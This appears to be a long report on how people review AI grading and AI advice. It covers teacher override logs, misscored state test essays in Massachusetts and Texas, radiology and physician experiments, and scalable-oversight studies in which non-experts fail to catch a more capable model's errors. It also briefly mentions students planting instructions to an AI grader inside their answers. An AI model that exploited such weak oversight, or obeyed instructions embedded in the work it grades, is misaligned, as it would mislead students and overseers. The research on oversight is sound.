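In another recent experiment, described in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' final grades from eight facts, including earlier grades, absences and parents' education. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction either before deciding or after making a first choice that they could revise. The order made no detectable difference to participants' errors, though those who chose first were less confident.

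This is weak evidence against the idea that hiding the AI's score until the teacher has chosen one prevents anchoring. But the advice came from a conventional statistical model, and the trainees could see two earlier grades, which probably gave them much the same information as the model had. An AI's score could mislead a teacher more easily when the teacher has to judge an essay by reading it. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped.

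### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues' experiment and the Beijing study agree more than their headline findings suggest. In both, reviewers who were clearly less accurate than the AI finished between their own accuracy and the AI's when they had its help. This was true of both groups in Chen and colleagues' experiment and of the trainee teachers in Beijing. The graduate students in Wu and colleagues' study were an exception. Alone, they were further from the lecturer's marks than the improved AI was, but with its help they seem to have come closer than it did. The experienced teachers in Beijing were about as accurate as the AI to begin with (0.71 against 0.73), and they finished ahead of it.

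The task probably helped them, because a teacher scoring an essay out of 20 can compromise with the AI, while a person who disagrees with a yes-or-no label has to pick a side. If the original mark was 14, the teacher's first score was 12 and the AI's was 15, a compromise of 13.5 is closer to the original mark than either score. When two markers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores cuts the typical error by about 30%. Anchoring on a good AI grader's score can therefore improve a mark, but anchoring on one that is always two points too generous adds part of that error to the mark.

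The AI's quality also varied for reasons that don't apply in most classrooms. On the Chinese essays, GPT-4 with only the official rubric reached a QWK of 0.53, the same as the untrained markers. Adding example essays raised it to 0.67. Xiao and colleagues gave their teachers a better system, which the researchers had trained on essays from the same exams. A teacher who pastes a rubric into a chatbot is using a model without that training, although today's models are far better than GPT-4 was.

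The Beijing system's training makes the study's accuracy results harder to interpret, because the system learned to imitate marks given under the same exam guidelines as the reference marks. A teacher who moved toward its scores was partly moving toward those examiners' habits, and the study counts this as greater accuracy. Wu and colleagues' store of marking cases may have had the same effect, especially if it included cases marked by the lecturer who supplied the reference marks. Labelled examples also mattered in the praise experiment. When Chen and colleagues removed all four from the prompt of a related model, GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 85% to 65%.

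When the AI and the reference scores share a source, a teacher with a different but defensible standard looks like a bad reviewer whenever they overrule the AI. Following the AI is less likely to look like an improvement when the sources differ, as with a general chatbot and a teacher's own rubric. A fair test would use reference scores from several markers who had no part in building the AI.

It would also use working teachers, who are missing from most of these studies. One of the trials that Goulas and colleagues have registered would come closer, by asking school teachers to grade short pieces of work with AI grades that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with or without a rationale. Researchers could use the results to estimate both d and f for the people who do the reviewing in schools. The registry lists the trial as still in development.

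## Records of AI marking in schools and state tests

Software that shows a person an AI's mark can also log whether the person changed it. A few platforms and researchers have published such logs, and reporters have described marking errors found in state tests. Most of these records cover ordinary marking, which experiments can only imitate. But they rarely include an independent second mark, so they usually can't show whether a reviewer's change was right.

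### Override rates from 3% to 64%

Studitory is an online platform where Australian students practise for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's AI grader, which writes marking criteria for each question from official syllabus documents and then marks the answer against them. Between 31 January and 7 March 2026, the platform processed 3,166 answers, and someone overrode the mark on 92 of them (2.9%).

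Xu and colleagues do not say who could override a mark. It may have been a tutor, a member of Studitory's staff or the student. They designed the marking stage to run without human judgement, and the marks were for practice, so it may have been nobody's job to check them. It is also unclear how many marks there were to override. The platform logged only 544 AI marking entries over the same period, and Xu and colleagues do not explain how these relate to the 3,166 answers. If only 544 answers had an AI mark, the override rate was 17%.

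Reviewers changed far more in a laboratory study. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 university instructors and teaching assistants to grade five project reports from a master's course in data visualisation. A language model proposed scores and comments for each criterion. The participants changed an average of 64% of the proposals for one of the two groups of criteria, which the tool calls Reference Metrics. This figure includes reworded comments as well as changed scores.

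The two records of reviewed feedback from Michigan and Brazil fall in between.

| Setting | What people reviewed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Studitory, Australia, 2026 | Marks on practice answers | 2.9% |
| Economics course, Michigan, 2025 | Yes-or-no judgements on rubric items | 11.3% |
| Tutoria platform, Brazil | Comments on short answers | 22.2% |
| CoGrader sessions, 2024 | Scores and comments on project reports | 64% |

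Differences in attention probably explain much of the range. Researchers paid the CoGrader participants, gave them about 50 minutes to try out the system and grade five reports, and asked for a final score, letter grade and ranking. People are also likely to use a tool more carefully when they know researchers are studying how they use it. On Studitory, by contrast, a mark stood unless somebody chose to change it.

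CoGrader's design also encouraged participants to change scores. They corrected the AI's scores on a few benchmark reports, and the model then regraded the other reports by comparing them with those. Participants may therefore have made some of the changes to show the model what standard to use.

The studies also used different models and graded different kinds of work. The CoGrader sessions took place in summer 2024, and participants rated the reliability of the AI's first scores at 4.9 out of 7, against 6.1 after the regrading. Xu and colleagues tested their system with GPT-5, a later model. Two markers have less room to disagree about an answer worth four marks than about a project's originality.

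The stakes were low in both records, so they don't explain the gap between the two. Studitory's marks were for practice, and the university had already graded the five project reports. A teacher whose marks go on a student's transcript might check more carefully than either group did, but neither record includes such a case.

Final grades can be wrong even when teachers often override the AI. The 12 CoGrader participants gave grades ranging from C to A− to one report that had originally received a B−. Their average scores were higher than the original scores on four of the five reports, by up to 4.8 points out of 100, though their final scores correlated with the originals at 0.90. The CoGrader team did not report how close the AI's unedited scores were to the originals, so the edits may have improved the grades, worsened them or made no difference.

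### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

The 92 overrides of Studitory's 3,166 marks, a rate of 2.9%, don't show how accurate the marks were. If 97% were right, about 95 were wrong, and the overrides could have corrected nearly all of them. If 80% were right, about 633 were wrong, and the overrides would have left at least 541 of them in place.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs don't show whether people agreed with the marks or just left them alone. Nobody had entered a reason for any override, and the rating and comment fields were empty.

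The paper's own accuracy test makes the optimistic reading unlikely. It compared AI marks with one tutor's marks on 37 test answers. GPT-5, prompted directly with the syllabus and a few marked examples, scored 0.81 for agreement with the tutor, on a measure that uses the same formula as QWK. The platform's more elaborate system scored lower. The tutor had marked under time pressure and made a few mistakes, but someone who checked every mark the platform gave would probably have changed more than 3% of them.

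One answer in that test shows how a single fault can affect many marks. The question asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening deficit in Australia's current account, which records its trade and income flows with other countries. The tutor gave the answer 4 out of 4 and called it a "model response". The AI grader gave it 1, because the researchers had set it to require arguments on both sides whenever a question says "discuss". Under the official glossary, students may also give points on one side only, and Xu and colleagues agree that the setting was wrong.

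With that setting, the AI grader would put any one-sided answer to a "discuss" question in the lowest band. An override would correct one student's mark but leave the setting unchanged. Since nobody recorded reasons for the overrides, the log would not show that several had the same cause. A student practising alone would also find it hard to object, because they may not know what examiners accept.

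Not every disagreement in the test was the AI's mistake. The tutor gave 0 to an answer full of spelling errors and called it incomprehensible, but the AI grader gave it 1 out of 4 because it identified a point about tax avoidance and environmental damage.

Some students wrote instructions to the grader in their answers, and the system gave 0 marks in every case the researchers observed. Those cases would not include any attempt that worked without anyone noticing.

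### A pilot in Washington State

Teachers can use an AI grader heavily and still distrust it. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a platform that drafts rubrics, scores and comments. Nineteen teachers of grades 8 to 12 near Seattle ran 58 assessments in 33 classrooms, and students submitted 936 pieces of work. The AI graded a median of 92% of the submitted work, and over 80% in more than three quarters of the classrooms.

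The teachers nevertheless found the scores unreliable. One said that the tool "scored some students out of 20 points and others out of 10" on an assessment worth 10. Another said it took points off for things that were not in the rubric. Teachers liked the written comments better. Of the 13 who answered a survey, 57% found the feedback clear and useful, 24% found it vague or unhelpful, and 18% (only two or three teachers) found it incorrect or misleading.

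The heavy use is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. The researchers paid teachers to take part and asked each of them to run two assessments on the platform, according to *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same pilot. Students could also start the AI grading themselves if their teacher allowed it, so some of the 92% may be scores that no teacher asked for or used. Several teachers treated the AI's output as a first draft, and one said, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

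Tian and colleagues don't report how many scores the teachers changed, so it's unclear from the records whether the teachers checked as much as they said. The Greek experiment is a reason for caution, because teachers there doubted AI grading but still corrected only about half of the error when a grade was too harsh. The Washington teachers were also volunteers, and some of the researchers worked for the company behind the platform.

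Teachers described faults they could see in a single student's result, such as a wrong total or a deduction for something outside the rubric. Sometimes students noticed first. One English teacher said students asked whether their grades were accurate because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. None of the teachers quoted in the study mentioned scores that were bunched together, or scores that were all too high or too low by the same amount.

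Liu and colleagues also found that trust was lowest in mathematics and computer science and highest in English and Spanish. This doesn't match what is known about accuracy, since models tend to agree with human markers more closely on structured questions than on essays. One possible reason is that wrong marks are easier to spot in mathematics, where a teacher can see at once that a correct answer has lost a point. If so, English teachers may trust the scores more partly because the mistakes are harder to see. But the platform also struggled with uploaded files and technical work, which could by itself explain the lower trust.

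### The misscored essays in Massachusetts

In 2025 a teacher found a scoring fault in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) that several layers of official checks had missed. The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs the test with a contractor, Cognia.

Massachusetts had prepared for automated scoring over several years. Massachusetts DESE (2019) reported that an engine had scored close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests as a trial, after people had scored them for the official results. An earlier pilot on a single essay question had found very high agreement with expert scorers. Both studies tested how well the engine marks when it is working as intended.

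By 2024 the engine was in use, and Massachusetts DESE (2024) described how the state checked it. Trained people first score thousands of essays. The contractor feeds these into the engine, then tests it on other essays that people have scored. The engine passes any essay it can't score to a person. Throughout the scoring, people also score a percentage of the essays as a quality check. In 2025 that share was 10%, according to a DESE spokesperson in Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

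In mid-July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

After the state heard about the problem, Cognia investigated and rescored the affected essays. It also reviewed the spread of scores in randomly selected batches of essays. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been misscored, and these came from 145 districts. Boston.com describes this as one or two students in each affected district, but the average is almost ten essays per district.

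A state spokesperson told Boston.com that "a technical issue led to some student essays not being scored accurately". The spokesperson said that each year DESE gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems, that it learned of this problem during that period, and that the issue was resolved in early August. In the statement, the spokesperson did not say what the technical issue was or why the state's own checks had missed it.

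The dates don't quite fit that account. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) scheduled the release of preliminary results for 6 August, about three weeks after the Lowell teacher reported the problem, and gave districts from 6 to 11 August to report discrepancies. Training slides for districts from Massachusetts DESE (2025) mention an earlier release of some data, which is probably what the teacher had seen. If the schedule held, districts had six days during the summer holidays to find errors through the formal process.

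### Which checks missed the fault

Testing the engine before use could not have caught a temporary fault that appeared later. The rule that sends difficult essays to people did not catch the error in the Lowell essay either, because it applies only when the engine detects an essay it can't score, and the engine gave this one a 0, which is a valid score.

The 10% human check should have had a good chance of finding the fault. If the misscored essays were spread evenly, about 140 of them were among the 75,000 or so that a person also scored. It is unknown why they did not raise an alarm, but one possible reason is that 140 more disagreements would hardly change the overall agreement rate. Two expert raters give the same score to at most about 81% of essays, so even an engine working properly would disagree with a person on 14,000 or more of the 75,000.

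A list of the largest gaps between engine and human scores would have been much more useful than an average. An essay that the engine scored 0 and a person scored 6 would appear near the top, and a dozen such essays would suggest a fault. The human check may also have missed the affected essays, if they were in a batch that people weren't sampling.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10% of the essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. A random 10% is enough to detect a fault that affects 1,400 essays, as long as someone looks at the large gaps between the human and AI scores. But it is not enough to protect individual students, because no person sees nine out of ten misscored essays unless the sample leads to a wider search.

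Unlike the engine and the contractor's scorers, the teacher knew the students and had a reason to look at these particular essays, which came from the teacher's own school. The teacher would normally have seen the students' writing throughout the year, and a scorer who doesn't know the writer can't notice that a result is out of character.

None of this required knowledge of AI. A trained scorer who had read the third essay would have seen that it didn't deserve a 0, but apparently nobody had read it. The scores on the other two essays were off by one or two points and might not have raised suspicion on their own. The Lowell case is therefore good evidence that teachers can catch large errors in work by students they know. It is much weaker evidence that they can catch small errors, or errors in work by students they have never met.

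### New Jersey's new tests

New Jersey also uses machines to score most essays in its new state tests, about 75% of them according to a newsletter from ClassCloud, an education technology company. People score the rest, a much larger share than in Massachusetts. The newsletter reports that the state awarded Cambium Assessment a two-year, $58.7 million contract to develop the tests.

How much protection this gives depends on how the state picks that quarter. A random sample would let the state estimate how often the engine is wrong on the rest. If the state instead picks essays that are hard for the engine to score, people will correct more errors, but their scores will be little help in judging the engine's accuracy on the essays that are easy for it. The Lowell essay with the 0 might have been in that easier group. ClassCloud gives no results from the new tests, so their errors and corrected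 scores can't yet be compared with those from other states.

### Rescoring in Texas

Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored open-ended answers on Texas's STAAR tests, and people review about a quarter of the scores. The state hired almost 10,000 fewer human scorers in 2024 than in 2023, when it used roughly 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle's *making the grade*.

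Texas officials say the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one answer to the next. But a chatbot's underlying model doesn't normally learn between essays either. The engine may well still work differently from the general-purpose models that teachers use, so its error rate is not a guide to how often those models err.

School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 requests, about one for every five requests.

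Computers had assigned 58% of the scores that were later raised, and people had assigned the other 42%. These figures do not clearly show that computers scored less accurately than people. If people first scored about a quarter of the answers, districts challenged human and computer scores equally often, and both were equally accurate, people would have accounted for only about a quarter of the corrections. The comparison is rough because people may have received the harder answers, and districts that distrust the engine may have challenged its scores more often. A fair comparison would also need the number of requests for each kind of score.

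A raised score does not always mean the first score was wrong. Districts naturally pick answers whose scores look too low, and a second marker will tend to score those higher even if both scores are defensible.

A separate review that summer also changed scores. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that, according to the state agency, about 27,200 students gained credit on reading questions that require a typed word, number or phrase. Experts made these changes in an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams, and the agency said the engine had scored none of the answers. As a result, five districts and nine schools received higher ratings, including a Galveston middle school that had initially earned a D.

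The agency defended its mix of human and machine scoring by telling Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results.

### Errors that nobody reported

The number of errors on record depends on how many people look for them. In Texas, requests for rescoring tripled between 2025 and 2026, while corrections doubled. The share of requests that led to a higher score fell from roughly 31% to 21%, which makes sense if districts had started with the most suspicious scores. The roughly 43,000 additional requests still produced about 6,600 more corrections.

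Marking in Texas may not have worsened in 2026. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that districts used to request rescoring rarely, and attributed the rise in requests to greater awareness of automated scoring and the review process. If she is right, districts made so few requests in 2024 (2,758) that students' records probably still contain many scores from that year that a person would have raised. If even 1% of a million unchallenged scores were too low, 10,000 students would be affected, not far short of the 13,300 whose scores the state raised in 2026.

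Records of this kind are also likely to miss scores that are too high. Texas districts have strong reason to challenge low scores, since the state has taken over four districts for poor results since October 2025, according to The Austin Chronicle. But they have no reason to challenge generous scores, and students and parents seldom complain about a good mark. An engine that was too lenient could therefore run for years without anyone reporting a case.

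The Massachusetts figure of 1,400, about 0.2% of the total, counts only the essays that Cognia traced to one technical fault. It leaves out ordinary scoring errors, such as an essay that deserved a 5 and got a 3 while the engine was working normally. It also doesn't show how many similar faults went unnoticed in other years, when no teacher happened to compare a surprising score with the essay.

Massachusetts already collects most of the data it would need to estimate unreported scoring errors, because people also score a tenth of the essays the engine scores. If they work without seeing the engine's score, the state could publish how often the two scores differ by two points or more and which is higher. Ordinary classrooms seldom have such a record.

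## Experiments with AI advice in medicine and other fields

Doctors who use AI readings of scans and tests, like teachers who use AI grading, have to decide how far to trust the AI's judgement. Experiments with doctors can help show whether the mistakes teachers make when reviewing AI grades are unique to teachers or common wherever people use AI advice.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

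Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. Depending on the round, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019 rather than a language model, gave the probability that each condition was present. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output on 50 example patients.

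Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists as the standard, much as essay researchers use human scores. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not change the radiologists' average accuracy, although their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, cut the radiologists' average error by 4%.

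The researchers explain the result with a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading, a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

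Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If that evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, a chance of 50%. If the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing and the chance should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes to about 30% in both cases, which is too small a change in the first and an unjustified change in the second.

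A teacher and an AI grader also read the same essay, so a teacher who treats the AI's score as an independent opinion makes the same mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given how radiologists used the AI's predictions. The best arrangement gives most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For one common finding, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis had a very high cost, radiologists would take part in only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI.

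Schools can't easily copy this arrangement because it sorts cases by the AI's own probability. That probability was informative for X-rays, but the confidence ratings that Corsi and colleagues collected from language models on university assignments carried no useful information. Agarwal and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

### Why doctors and teachers seem to disagree

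The radiologists' neglect of the AI is compatible with the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI grades because the two experiments made different comparisons. The Greek experiment compared an AI's advice with a colleague's, and the radiology experiment compared it with the person's own reading. Someone can trust an AI more than a colleague and still trust it less than its accuracy warrants. The quality of the advice also differed. The proposed grade in Greece was always wrong, so any weight on it was too much, while the radiologists' AI outperformed most of them.

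A Danish experiment is a closer match to the Greek one because it also kept the advice the same and changed only its source. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave written cases of suspected urinary tract infection to 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The physicians estimated the chance of infection from the symptoms, then again after seeing a test result. Some learned that the result came from a dipstick, the test strip that doctors routinely use, and others that it came from an AI tool. Both tests were described as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one.

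The Danish physicians changed their estimates 41% less after an AI result than after a dipstick result. About a third of those who saw AI results largely ignored them, compared with about 7% for the dipstick. The AI label reduced the influence of advice in Denmark but increased the influence of a harsh grade in Greece. The comparison source probably matters, because Danish physicians know the dipstick from training and daily practice, while Greek teachers knew nothing about the colleague who had supposedly given the grade.

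The physicians also misread what the AI's results meant. At the stated accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so a doctor who starts at 50% should go up to 67% or down to 25%. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection. They had no such rule for the AI and did not work one out from its accuracy figures. Teachers using an AI grader also lack such a rule, and they usually don't have accuracy figures either.

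In other cases, the physicians saw both results. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which made the dipstick largely redundant, but they changed their estimates as much as physicians who believed the two were independent. Agarwal and colleagues found the same double counting. The cases and the AI tool were hypothetical, so doctors might respond differently to a tool they had used for months.

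Doctors sometimes accept AI advice over their own judgment. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's recommendation. When it differed from their own diagnosis, they accepted it 79% of the time. Professors accepted it less often (66%) than senior residents (84%) or junior residents (80%). When clinicians accepted a differing recommendation, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time.

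Rejecting the AI was riskier. Professors who rejected its advice reached the right final diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. Experience seems to have helped clinicians choose when to disagree, but the numbers are small and even the professors were wrong in most of these cases.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Teachers rarely find out whether an AI's score was right. Reviewers who do see the outcome might learn which advice to ignore, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with two groups of 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the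 patient recovered.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 70 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

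Their rating for the "low" patients was therefore almost exactly right. Their mistake was in the other group, where the average physician withheld the drug from only about 3 of 30 patients and so had little to compare the recoveries with. Following the AI had limited the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. A teacher who checks only suspicious scores has a similar problem, because they learn little about errors in the scores that look normal.

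In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 instead of 0.

These physicians had less information than they would in practice, where they would know the patient's history and might know whether the AI had passed any tests. The experiment also had no group whose labels came from a person. An earlier version with members of the public gave similar results without presenting the labels as AI-based, so the physicians may have been trusting labels in general rather than AI in particular. The experiments still show that seeing outcomes isn't always enough to make reviewers question wrong advice.

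### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how this result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

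The same three researchers now use AI agents to find studies, extract the numbers and update the analysis, which covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, in which people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The pattern is almost the same as in 2024, although nearly all the studies are new.

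The second figure probably makes combinations of people and AI look slightly worse than they are. Each experiment measures people and AI with some random error, so picking the higher of the two averages tends to overstate how good the better one is. Results also varied a great deal between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen with a particular AI grader. The gain over people alone is more relevant to a school that doesn't know whether its teachers or its AI grader are more accurate, because it can't simply choose the better one.

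Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and explanations brought no reliable gain in the experiment on tutors' praise. Explanations may also have helped only by making people defer more to an accurate AI, as in the used-car experiment. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this too is a correlation.

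Some human-AI teams do outperform the AI alone, as people working with GPT-4o did in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They also did better with GPT-4o than without it, even on questions it could not solve alone, where copying its answers would not have helped.

### People who supervise a model that knows more

Most of the reviewers described so far could have done the task themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, deliberately choose people who can't. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model answered them better than either the people or the model did alone.

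Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first experiment, 192 members of the public each answered four questions, discussing each with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversations, barely better than guessing between two answers, and 71% of the time afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always giving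 the model's initial answer.

The participants were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 38%. The overall figures imply that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right. Like the tutors who judged praise, whose rates were similar, they corrected fewer errors than they introduced. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participants had not really caught the error themselves.

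More time did not solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Those who saw only the answer were right on 74% of the questions, and those who also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, were right on 73%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

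Showing people both sides of a question may work better. In the first experiment, participants who read the model's arguments for both answers did better when its own answer was wrong, though not overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific developments. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% when they read a debate, but went from 51% to 49% when a single AI adviser argued for one claim.

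The single adviser argued for the false claim half the time, so following it could not help. A real AI grader is usually built to give the right score, which makes it harder to beat. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly. Teachers can see the essay, so grading is closer to the conditions in which debate helped less.

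### How the settings differ

These experiments apply to grading only as far as the settings are similar. The table compares the settings on the features most likely to affect whether someone catches an error.

| | Essay marking | Chest X-rays | Suspected urinary infection | Non-experts checking answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the truth come out? | No, only other markers' opinions | Rarely | Yes, from a laboratory culture in two to four days | Experts know it |
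| Who might notice an error? | Teacher, student or parent | Another doctor, or the patient if illness continues | Laboratory, doctor or patient | Only the researchers |
| Time per case | 10 to 12 minutes for a GCSE script | About 3 minutes | Part of a consultation | 7 to 20 minutes |
| Could the reviewer do it unaided? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with much uncertainty | Barely |
| Can the affected person object? | Yes, usually about low marks | Yes, by seeking a second opinion | Yes, by returning to the doctor | Nobody is affected |

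The most important difference is probably whether the reviewer could do the task unaided. A teacher marking in their own subject is more like a radiologist than like someone judging Lojban grammar. Pooled results suggest that people add most when they are better than the AI at the task. A teacher who uses an AI grader for a subject they don't know is much closer to the non-experts, and may not notice the change because the rubric and software look the same as they do in their own subject.

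AI errors are easier to measure in medicine, at least for infections, than in essay grading, which has no equivalent of a laboratory test. A clinic can compare an AI's predictions with laboratory results and count the errors, even if individual doctors learn little from the cases they see.

A student can compare their essay with the score and comments and might notice an error, whereas few patients can read their own X-ray. None of these experiments gave the affected person a chance to object, so they leave out a check that exists in schools. As in Texas, though, students' objections mostly catch marks that are too low.

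### Which grading findings recur

Reviewers' accuracy with AI advice often falls between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. This pattern appears in the pooled results and among Recchia and colleagues' participants, as it did among the tutors and the trainee teachers in Beijing. Reviewers in medicine, like teachers, both follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Neither the radiologists nor Michigan's teaching assistants saved time with AI, and the radiologists were slightly slower.

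The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague, whereas physicians in Denmark deferred less to advice when it was labelled as AI. The teachers were also willing to accept AI grades despite the doubts they expressed, but the evidence from physicians is mixed on whether doubts about AI reduce reliance on it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how closely they followed its labels. In Denmark, physicians who expressed scepticism about the tool were more likely to ignore it.

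None of these medical experiments directly tests the Greek contrast between harsh and lenient errors. The nearest parallel is the Danish physicians' weaker response to negative AI results, where following the AI would have meant withholding antibiotics. But the physicians gave positive and negative results about the same weight, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to missing the difference in how informative the results were, not to caution about leaving an infection untreated.

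## Rules on human review and the forms of review that have been tested

In both grading and medicine, human reviewers miss some of an AI's errors and change some of its correct answers. The European Union's AI Act, which treats many AI graders as high-risk systems, still relies on human review. Researchers and software companies have tried to change how the review works, for example by hiding the AI's score until the teacher has chosen one.

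### What EU law asks of the reviewer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts heavy duties on systems intended for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include evaluating what students have learned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish between summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only tools for summative assessment are high-risk, including those that propose intermediate grades if the grades count towards a final one. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

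| Tool | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses when deciding grades | Yes |
| Gives students feedback on pronunciation that teachers don't use for grading | No |
| Calculates the average of grades already given | No, exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading for a person to investigate | No, exempt because it doesn't replace the teacher's judgement |

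By this standard, a tool that drafts comments only after a teaching assistant has set the grade, as in the American homework trial, would probably not be high-risk. A tool that proposes the grade is high-risk even if a teacher approves every grade. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

A general chatbot into which teachers paste essays is harder to classify, because its classification depends on the developer's intended purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can become its provider and take on the developer's duties. The original developer must normally help the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A school could therefore end up with duties it cannot meet.

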